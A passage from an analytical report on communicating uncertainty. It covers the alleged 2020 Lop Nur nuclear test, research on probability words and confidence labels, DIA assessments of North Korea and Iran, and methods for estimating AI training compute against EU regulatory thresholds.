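NORSAR found the same weak signal and estimated that, if an explosion caused it, the yield would have been 3 to 15 tonnes. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But Liang quotes NORSAR's warning that an earthquake can produce a very similar signal, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

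NORSAR also could not locate the event precisely. The CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, according to Osugi, whereas American officials placed the event at the site itself.

Small seismic events are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched three days of CTBTO data for signals that resembled past events. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the area for those days, an hour and twenty minutes after the alleged test and too strong to be mistaken for it. Kitov's method found 30 events, including 12 on 22 June. An analyst would still have to check them, but their times and locations suggest that most came from mining and other industry.

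This background helps to explain how NORSAR and the US government could look at the same signal and reach different conclusions. Suppose 80 percent of small explosions and 20 percent of small earthquakes produce this wave pattern at a single station, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. An analyst who starts with a 5 percent chance that an unexplained event in the area was an explosion would raise it to about 17 percent after seeing the pattern. An analyst who already put the chance at 50 percent, because of secret intelligence about an explosion on that date, would raise it to 80 percent.

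Washington's greater certainty could therefore be reasonable, but only if it has that intelligence. The case is weak on the seismic signal alone, and an official who presents the signal as the main evidence invites other governments to judge the case on that basis.

### How decoupling changes the yield

Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes if the explosion was nuclear, or 5 tonnes if it was conventional. Space War reports that these estimates assumed an explosion "fully coupled in hard rock", meaning nothing muffled it. The formula used for North Korea gives about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, although it is less reliable for explosions this small.

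But the United States also says that China muffled the test. If so, the 10-tonne figure is too low, by an amount that depends on the cavity and the rock.

| Assumption | Seismic yield reduced by | True yield if the signal looks like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No decoupling | 1 | 10 tonnes |
| Long cavity, similar to a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
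| Large cavity in salt, the best result on record | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

The tunnel figures come from conventional explosions that Kitov cites, and the others come from a National Academies report that Liang summarizes. Experts disagree about which row fits Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, which makes it doubtful that the salt figure applies.

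Decoupling would also have been a major engineering job. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of about 12 to 15 metres. Radioactive gas might still escape through cracks in hard rock, and nobody has announced detecting such gas.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German institute SWP, treats an assumption as evidence. It assumes decoupling to get a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, then argues that a yield this large "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion. Without that assumption, the yield is about 10 tonnes, which less than half a truckload of conventional explosives could match.

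SWP also suggests that the second seismic event was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, but a collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion. Locations based on so little data may be far off, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but the data do not support one either. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, which is more defensible than some of its arguments for a test.

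Monitoring may improve, as the United States set off a conventional explosion underground on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting decoupled tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). But better monitoring will not establish what happened in 2020. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) points out that the CTBTO cannot pursue the case without on-site inspections, which are unavailable until the treaty enters into force, and that the case gets harder to resolve as years pass.

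### How "no detection" became "no test"

On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, quoted the CTBTO's first statement almost word for word but left out the 500-tonne limit that Floyd had given in it. Li then said the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

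The CTBTO (2025) had made this inference easier by claiming in October 2025 that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". If that were literally true, no detection would mean no test. The text of its January 2026 article on the years since North Korea's last test refers more carefully to tests "declared or detected", but the headline calls the period "test-free".

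Rodgers and Bermudez, who work at a Washington think tank, found no visible change at one part of Lop Nur between satellite images taken in March and on 25 June 2020, and no seismic event at the site in several databases. They also cited the CTBTO's first statement "to further confirm this point", but it was hardly independent confirmation, since an event too small to appear in public databases could also fall below the CTBTO's detection limit. They acknowledged that the test might have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above, and called the public evidence inconclusive.

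Kitov gives three possible explanations for a non-detection: the event was too small for the network to record, the network recorded it but the data centre missed it, or there was no event. The first is a serious possibility here because the centre's catalogue for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. By the formula above, an explosion of that magnitude in hard rock has a yield of about 250 tonnes, roughly 50 times the yield calculated for the 2020 signal.

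A non-detection is stronger evidence that no test took place when the network was more likely to identify one. Suppose an analyst starts by assuming a 50% chance that a test took place. The detection rates below are illustrative.

| Suspected test | Chance of identifying it | Chance that it took place, after no identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, not muffled | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 300 tonnes, not muffled | 60 percent | 29 percent |
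| 10 tonnes, or a larger test muffled to look like 10 | 5 percent | 49 percent |

In the first case, the lack of a detection is almost proof that no test took place, but in the last it is almost no evidence at all. Li's argument would have been strong against an allegation of an ordinary one-kiloton explosion, but DiNanno had alleged a muffled test.

The 500-tonne limit is not a sharp boundary either. The network detected North Korea's 2006 test, which was only about 340 tonnes by the formula. In April 2026, Floyd told reporters that the organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw. This describes the limit better than a single cut-off, which encourages people to assume that the network detects everything above the line and nothing below it.

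The opposite mistake is to treat the network's detection limit as evidence of a test. China's ability to muffle an explosion would explain why the network had not identified one, but it does not make it more likely that China conducted one.

An organization reporting a non-detection should therefore state what it looked for, the smallest event it would expect to identify, the conditions under which that limit holds, and anything it found but could not explain. With the information in its two statements, the CTBTO could have written on 6 February: "We have not identified a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Our stations recorded two very small seismic events in the region that day, and we cannot tell what caused them. We would expect to identify an explosion of 500 tonnes or more in solid rock. We cannot exclude a smaller explosion, or a larger one muffled by a cavity."

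## How readers interpret graded statements

China's ambassador could present the CTBTO's non-detection as proof that no test took place because he left out its 500-tonne limit. Readers who see a whole statement can also misunderstand it. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same information in different wordings, mostly with examples from climate science, intelligence and criminal trials. Many participants were students or online volunteers, but a few experiments used national security officials.

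### Probability words with and without ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, defines its probability words in a table, as intelligence agencies do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the words as the table defines them. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence.

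| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When sentences did not include the IPCC's probability ranges, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of all participants put "very likely" below 70 percent. Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 percent.

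Access to the table helped much less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. Only 13.5 percent of these ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's definition when readers could open the table, compared with 6.1 percent when they could not. A minister who has to look up "likely" in an annex is in much the same position as the readers who could open the table.

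*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, readers read the words as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27 percent of participants understood the words as the IPCC meant them, and 40 percent did when the numerical range was next to the word.

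Most people gave answers that did not match the range, even when they could see it. Budescu suggested to Verma and colleagues that participants' own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their estimates, although the instructions stressed that nobody was asking for their opinions. A minister's firm views about North Korea might similarly influence how they interpret an intelligence report.

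N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need to change the format, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since someone who thinks "very likely" means 70 percent does not know there is anything to object to. Delegates who work with IPCC reports for years may well do better than the study's participants, but the study tested only members of the public.

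Another option is to change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that readers understood word lists built this way better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. For the climate terms, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the new definitions matched around 40 percent of readers' estimates, compared with 26 percent for the old ones. The improvement came from scoring the same answers against different ranges, so readers were no better at telling one word from another. An agency that adopted such a list would also have to accept a wider range of probabilities for "very likely".

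### Is the word needed at all?

If readers rely mostly on the numeric range, an agency could drop the word. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast that half would survive, or that half would die. The forecast used NATO's terms "likely" (60 to 90 percent) or "unlikely" (10 to 40 percent), and participants saw the word, the range or both.

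When participants saw only the word, their median estimate was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the typical reader learned almost nothing from the forecast. Participants who had seen NATO's full table gave ranges that overlapped with NATO's by an average of 40 percent. The overlap works out at roughly 70 percent both for the range alone and for the range with the word, so adding the word made little difference.

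The result for words alone probably exaggerates the problem. Many participants in that group answered exactly 50 percent, and when Mandel and Irwin excluded them, the medians for both words fell within NATO's ranges. About 11 percent of the group gave 50 percent as their lowest, highest and best estimate, perhaps because they were unable to turn a word into a number. The scenario may also have prompted the answer, because "half" of the civilians was the only quantity in the forecast for people who saw no range.

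Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that when people retold uncertain statements from official documents, numbers were more likely than words to be repeated accurately and without bias. In the Libyan case, however, commentators repeated the official's "90 percent" correctly but attached it to a different claim.

### Do numbers make readers too sure?

Many intelligence officials avoid numbers because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel, and on about 3,000 online participants.

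In one scenario, special forces could try to rescue three hostages from a compound in Syria. Half of the officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead. If numbers created false certainty, the officials who read numbers should have been keener to act and less willing to wait for more information.

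The opposite happened. At one college, 199 officials rated this scenario on a seven-point scale. Average support for the raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. The evidence from the other college was weaker. Its 208 officials considered the raid, a drone strike and military aid, and numbers lowered their average support across the three scenarios by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

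Numbers may have made officials think harder about the risks. A reader can multiply 65 percent by 80 percent and see that the raid had only a 52 percent chance of bringing the hostages home, but can't easily work that out from "likely" and "very likely".

The two versions may also have conveyed different risks. The verbal version described civilian casualties as "unlikely", and the numerical version gave a 35 percent chance. In earlier research that Friedman and colleagues cite, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. Officials who saw the number may therefore have believed that the risk to civilians was about twice as high. If so, their caution was a sensible response to a higher risk, and the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to a number that matched their understanding of "unlikely".

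The concern about false certainty had more support when officials made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, officials judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Answers given as percentages were on average 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for answers chosen from seven phrases. The percentage answers were also 14 percent less accurate on a standard measure of error, or 6 to 11 percent less accurate when the researchers converted the phrases into numbers in other ways. Someone who is fairly sure but wants to leave room for doubt might write 95 percent, whereas "very likely" would mean only about 80 percent.

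The extra error came mainly from the weakest forecasters. Among officials who were more accurate than average, those who used numbers did not do significantly worse. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports tests of 1,894 national security officials, who were generally overconfident but performed significantly better after two minutes of training.

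Using numbers does not consistently make an analyst more credible. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that the format affected forecasters' credibility when they had given an event a low probability, but not when they had given it a high one. In the low-probability case, forecasters kept more credibility with numbers if the forecast turned out wrong, and with words if it turned out right. The study also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. This difference matters for an agency that is supposed to inform a decision without recommending one.

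Writers can take advantage of vague words. In one experiment in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers, and they used vague wording strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. A company that accuses a rival of copying its model would have a similar incentive.

### Why an official waits

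Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied confidence rather than probability. They split confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could change the estimate. They gave 223 people at the US National War College three scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability and then a short statement about each part of confidence. The probability was 15 percentage points higher for some readers than for others.

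All three parts influenced the officials' answers. The prospect of new information affected their willingness to wait, which they rated from 1 to 7, far more than it affected any other answer.

| What the analysts reported | More work could change the estimate | More work would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when more work could help, whether or not the analysts agreed. When more work could not help, they still hesitated if the analysts disagreed. They were most ready to act when the analysts agreed and had little more to learn. The label "low confidence" alone does not show whether more work could help, so readers cannot tell whether to expect an answer soon or not at all.

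Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with two decisions. In 2007, the head of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with "low confidence" because nobody had found the programme's other parts. By Hayden's account, Bush decided against a strike because the low confidence would make it hard to justify. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb. In 2011, President Obama ordered a raid on a compound in Pakistan after advisers gave him estimates of between 60 and 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was living there. The evidence was weaker than in Syria, but the CIA had run out of ways to improve it, and bin Laden might have left if Obama had waited.

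The officials in the experiment read statements, for example that the analysts had little reliable evidence. They never saw the labels "high", "moderate" and "low confidence". The experiment therefore supports explaining weaknesses in the evidence, but it cannot show how people react to the labels alone.

The officials also read alone, with nothing at stake. A minister has to deal with advisers, rivals and journalists, and may see only an aide's summary. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that an experiment like theirs cannot predict how much support a real proposal would get. The experiment is better evidence of the direction of an effect, because each reader's version was chosen at random.

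### When weak support counts against

A likelihood ratio above 1 should always make a reader more inclined to believe the explanation it favours, even if only slightly. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) investigated what they call the weak evidence effect, in which such a ratio makes a reader less inclined to believe that explanation. Their participants were undergraduates and online volunteers who acted as jurors. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the study described a ratio of 4.5 as "weak or limited" support, 450 as "moderately strong" and 495,000 as "very strong".

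Suppose a juror thinks there is an even chance that the defendant is guilty. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 should raise this to 82 percent. A juror who hears the same evidence described as "weak or limited support" may instead lower it, say to 40 percent, as if the ratio were about 0.7 and the evidence favoured innocence.

This mistake is understandable. People expect a prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so if that evidence is "weak", they may conclude that the case is poor. A minister could reason the same way when a laboratory reports "weak support" for North Korean origin after months of work.

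Numbers appear to reduce the problem. In a follow-up experiment, 404 students and online volunteers read about a burglary trial in which an expert gave the strength of the evidence as a number, a phrase, a table or a visual scale. Those given numbers came closest to changing their minds by the intended amount and were the least likely to change them in the wrong direction.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the papers do not establish which format people understand best. None of the studies tested phrases such as the Forensic Science Regulator's "much more probable if A were true than if B were true". The meaning of such phrases also varies between scales. "Much more probable" starts at a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in an example scale from Morrison and colleagues, but ends at 1,000 on the Regulator's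 scale.

### One sentence in Congress, April 2013

Two reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, show how a confidence level can be treated outside an experiment. On 11 April 2013, two months after North Korea's third nuclear test, Representative Doug Lamborn read aloud a sentence from a classified DIA report at a televised hearing. The agency had mistakenly marked that one sentence unclassified. In it, the DIA assessed "with moderate confidence" that North Korea "currently has nuclear weapons capable of delivery by ballistic missiles", but "the reliability will be low".

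Press reports soon presented this as a finding by the Pentagon or the United States. Later that day, the Pentagon's spokesman said it would be inaccurate to suggest that North Korea had fully tested, developed or demonstrated such a capability. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the sentence was not an assessment by the intelligence community as a whole. A few days later, President Obama said the United States did not believe North Korea could put a nuclear warhead on a missile. Clapper then told senators that the agencies differed in how confident they were that such a weapon would work.

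The sentence named the DIA as its author but did not mention that other agencies disagreed. Readers who did not know that American agencies can reach different conclusions had no reason to doubt that this was the government's view. The full report may have made the disagreement clear, but the public had only one sentence of it.

The DIA's sentence also graded the evidence but gave no probability. The claim itself, that North Korea "has" the weapons, was unqualified. A reader could take that as near certainty, while the DIA might have meant a 60 percent chance.

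"Capable of delivery" was unclear too. It could mean that a warhead was small enough to fit on a missile, or that it would survive the flight and explode. North Korea could have had a small enough warhead without demonstrating that it would survive and explode, so the Pentagon's correction did not contradict the DIA. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining an event precisely before giving its probability, because otherwise readers may disagree about the event as well as the odds.

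If the agency did mean about 60 percent, it could have written: "The DIA thinks it likely (55 to 80 percent) that North Korea has a nuclear warhead small enough to fit on a missile. Other agencies are less sure. North Korea has not tested such a weapon in flight, and the DIA thinks it would often fail." Even if quoted alone, the first sentence would have included the author, the probability and a more precise claim.

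### "Low confidence" after the strikes on Iran, June 2025

On 22 June 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that the country's main enrichment facilities had been "obliterated". Two days later, CNN and The New York Times reported on a leaked DIA assessment. Its preliminary conclusion was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months and not destroyed its core parts.

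The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, stressed that it was preliminary and that the DIA had rated it low-confidence. Hegseth pointed out that the analysts had written it about a day and a half after the strikes, had acknowledged gaps in their information and had said the data they needed would take weeks to gather. The DIA also said in a statement that the assessment was low-confidence and not a final conclusion, and that nobody had been able to examine the sites.

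These were good reasons to expect the assessment to change, but new evidence could have moved the estimate either way, so they gave no reason to believe that the damage was worse than the DIA thought. The same gaps applied to the President's claim, which he had made even sooner after the strikes and without stating any doubt.

Suppose the analysts put the chance that the delay was only a matter of months at 65 percent, but thought that better evidence could move their estimate to anywhere between 40 and 85 percent. Even 40 percent would be far too high to dismiss. The public saw the label "low confidence" but neither the estimate nor the range, so officials could use the label as though it meant "probably false".

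Officials did have other evidence. On 25 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. In early July, the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. This was longer than the DIA's first estimate, but the DIA may have been estimating something else. The phrase "set back by months" did not specify which activity the strikes had delayed. A country with spare centrifuges and a hidden stock of material can lose a plant that takes years to rebuild and still be only months from enriching uranium somewhere else.

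In 2013, readers could easily overlook the DIA's "moderate confidence" next to its striking claim about North Korea. In 2025, officials repeated almost nothing from the agency's assessment except "low confidence." Neither label came with a probability or a reason, so people could mistakenly ignore it or treat it as a verdict on the whole report.

A fuller statement might have read: "Iran could probably (55 to 80 percent) resume enriching uranium within months. We wrote this within two days of the strikes, and nobody has inspected the underground halls. The damage could be lighter or heavier than we think. We expect much better evidence within weeks." An official determined to reject the assessment could still have done so, but quoting its doubts would have meant including the possibility that the damage was lighter than estimated.

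## Wording a finding about training compute

The officials who dismissed the DIA's assessment of Iran could cite a "low confidence" label that came without a probability. An office that estimates a model's training compute can usually avoid this problem by calculating the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. It first has to know which operations the total includes, because developers, regulators and researchers count different things as "training compute". A difference of a few percent can move a model across a legal threshold.

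### Three methods

The most common method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. If the model trains on the same text more than once, D counts its tokens each time. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then runs backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

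Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active at a time. Meituan says it was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) puts its training compute at about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would have given 3.4 × 10^26. The first figure is almost exactly the EU's threshold, and the second is more than three times California's.

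The second method uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report utilization.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disclosed enough about its V3 model for an analyst to use both methods. Its technical report of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. The first method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips were Nvidia H800s, with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format. At 35 percent utilization, the second method also gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement is reassuring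 but depends on assuming 35 percent utilization. The second method would give 2.8 × 10^24 at 30 percent and 4.7 × 10^24 at 50 percent.

Few developers disclose this much. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site and found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of them.

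An analyst who knows neither the data nor the hardware can only estimate compute from the model's performance. For each of many tests, Epoch fits a curve to the scores and compute of models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This works best when the models use compute with similar efficiency, but developers keep getting more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model's base version performs about as well as that of the older V4-Pro with far fewer active parameters, partly because of better training data. An analyst who relied on test scores could easily overestimate the newer model's compute.

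### What released weights leave out

Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the total depends on what they include. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) counts 748.5 billion in one DeepSeek model. An earlier count of 754.6 billion included 6.1 billion numbers that only describe how the file stores the weights, a difference of less than 1 percent. A more important choice is whether to include a lookup table with 196.6 billion entries, about a quarter of the total, since looking up an entry takes very little arithmetic.

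The number of tokens is much harder to establish, because it does not affect the size of the file. If the developer has not reported it, an analyst may be able to reconstruct it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of published models, multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes through it, or uses the number of training steps. Otherwise the analyst has to borrow a figure from a similar model. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used LongCat's 35 trillion tokens and arrived at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^25. Either figure looks like a measurement of K3, although the token count comes from LongCat.

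*Limite 1B* (2026) handles a similar gap better. It compares the compute of several small models and states its assumption that Qwen3.5 was trained on the 36 trillion tokens reported for its predecessor, Qwen3. It also warns that the total could be larger and that the training stages counted differ from model to model.

The weights also don't show how much compute went into post-training, the later stages that make a model more useful. In July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash with the same size and design as the April version. According to DeepSeek, the new version substantially outperformed the larger V4-Pro preview on several tests. Its improvement over the April version came from additional post-training. Applying 6ND with the original token count would give the same compute estimate for both versions of V4-Flash.

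Some post-training involves extra work that 6ND misses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and learns from the better ones. In some kinds of distillation, a teacher model also scores each piece of text. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds a term for each:

C = 6 × N × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D + 2 × N × D(generated)

The added terms have a factor of 2 because scoring or generating text only requires running a model forwards. If the model generates all its own training text and the teacher is the same size, the total is 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

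Discarded training runs leave no trace in the released file either. No established method can estimate total compute from the values of the weights alone. Researchers have found traces of the type of chip that created a model's starting weights. These traces are useful evidence in one of the cases below, but they do not show how many chips the developer used or for how long.

### What the EU counts

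The EU's rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission expects developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts toward the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing that does not improve the model |
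| Generating private training data, including data the developer then discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged or built on | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Exploratory research, and failed experiments with generated data |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |

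Under the guidelines' entry on distillation, a distilled model's total compute includes the compute used to run the parent model to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. This contradicts Technology's Legal Edge, cited in the background section, which reported that the parent's compute counts toward the total.

Developers can use either the hardware method or the operations method. They have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and their estimate has to be accurate, in their best judgment, to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

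The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

Whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses the threshold may depend on the exceptions. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model. The guidelines appear to exclude the compute used to train the specialists, because they are parent models in that distillation, but the distillation itself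 should count. At 10 operations per parameter per token, distillation on about 600 billion tokens would be enough to cross the threshold.

An analyst who calculated only 6ND would report that V4-Pro was below the threshold. It would be more accurate to report that V4-Pro was "within a few percent of the threshold before post-training", and the Commission could then see what to ask DeepSeek.

### A worked example

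Suppose a company releases a model with 40 billion active parameters but does not disclose how many tokens it used. A technical office looks at similar models and estimates 30 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 12 and 75 trillion. The central estimate of pre-training compute is:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation with 12 and 75 trillion tokens gives a 90 percent range of 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25.

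The true number of tokens could be 2.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. Because this uncertainty is multiplicative, the office should use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A minister who saw only the range might wrongly think the odds of exceeding the 10^25 threshold were about even, because the threshold is close to the middle of the range.

On a bell curve, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. The office can use this to calculate the chance of exceeding the threshold:

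- Standard deviation: ln(2.5) ÷ 1.645 = 0.557
- Distance from the central estimate to the threshold: ln(10 ÷ 7.2) = 0.329
- Distance in standard deviations: 0.329 ÷ 0.557 = 0.59

The chance of a result more than 0.59 standard deviations above the center is about 28 percent. That is "unlikely" on the US scale, where the word means a chance of 20 to 45 percent.

Under the nuclear laboratories' k=3 rule, the office could call a result "conclusive positive above" only if the central estimate were at least three standard deviations above the threshold, or about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To be equally sure that the model was below the threshold, it would need an estimate of about 1.9 × 10^24 or lower. Most estimates near the threshold would therefore be inconclusive. This standard is sensible for an accusation but much too strict for deciding whether to request information from a developer, which the Commission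 can do. A 28 percent chance is easily high enough to justify a request.

The office could mislead its minister with accurate numbers. It might write, "The model may have used up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the legal limit." This gives only the top of the range and wrongly calls the threshold a limit. Or it might write, "We have no conclusive evidence that the model exceeds the threshold, and our best estimate is well below it." This is true, but a busy minister would probably conclude that there was nothing to follow up.

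The 28 percent also covers only pre-training. If post-training and data generation added 40 percent more compute, the central estimate would rise to 1.01 × 10^25 and the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about even. The office should include these stages if it can estimate their compute, or say that it left them out.

A better summary would be: "Pre-training alone is unlikely (about 28 percent) to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the developer must notify the Commission. Our central estimate is 7 × 10^24, with a 90 percent range of 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Later training also counts toward this level. If it added 40 percent, the chance that the total exceeded 10^25 would be about even. We counted the parameters ourselves but inferred the number of tokens from similar models. The developer's records could settle the question."

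The last sentence matters because the developer can give a far more precise figure. If it reported a complete total of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, accurate to within 30 percent, the true figure would be between 5.0 and 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

### Epoch AI's labels

An office might take its estimate from Epoch AI's public database, which covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch's *AI scaling*. Epoch gives each record one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent range. The last two columns give the results of the calculation above for each label, using the same central estimate, 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

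| Label | 90 percent range | Typical basis | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Central estimate needed under k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | Reported figures, or an assumption only about utilization | 31 percent | 7 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | An important detail is missing, such as the number format | 41 percent | 7 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Plausible guesses about unreported hardware and training time | 44 percent | 5 × 10^27 |

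As the evidence gets worse, the probability moves toward 50 percent, so a speculative estimate can make a model look more likely to exceed the threshold than a good estimate would. A minister who sees 44 percent might think the office has found something, when it mostly lacks information. The office therefore has to explain the basis for the probability as well as give the number. Leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, and even one of them could hardly pass the k=3 test on a speculative estimate.

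Epoch uses "Confident" when the top of the range is nine times the bottom, and "Likely" when it is a hundred times the bottom. People who are used to intelligence reports can easily mistake "Confident" for "high confidence" and "Likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Epoch bases the label on whichever it knows least well of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the label may understate how well it knows the other two.

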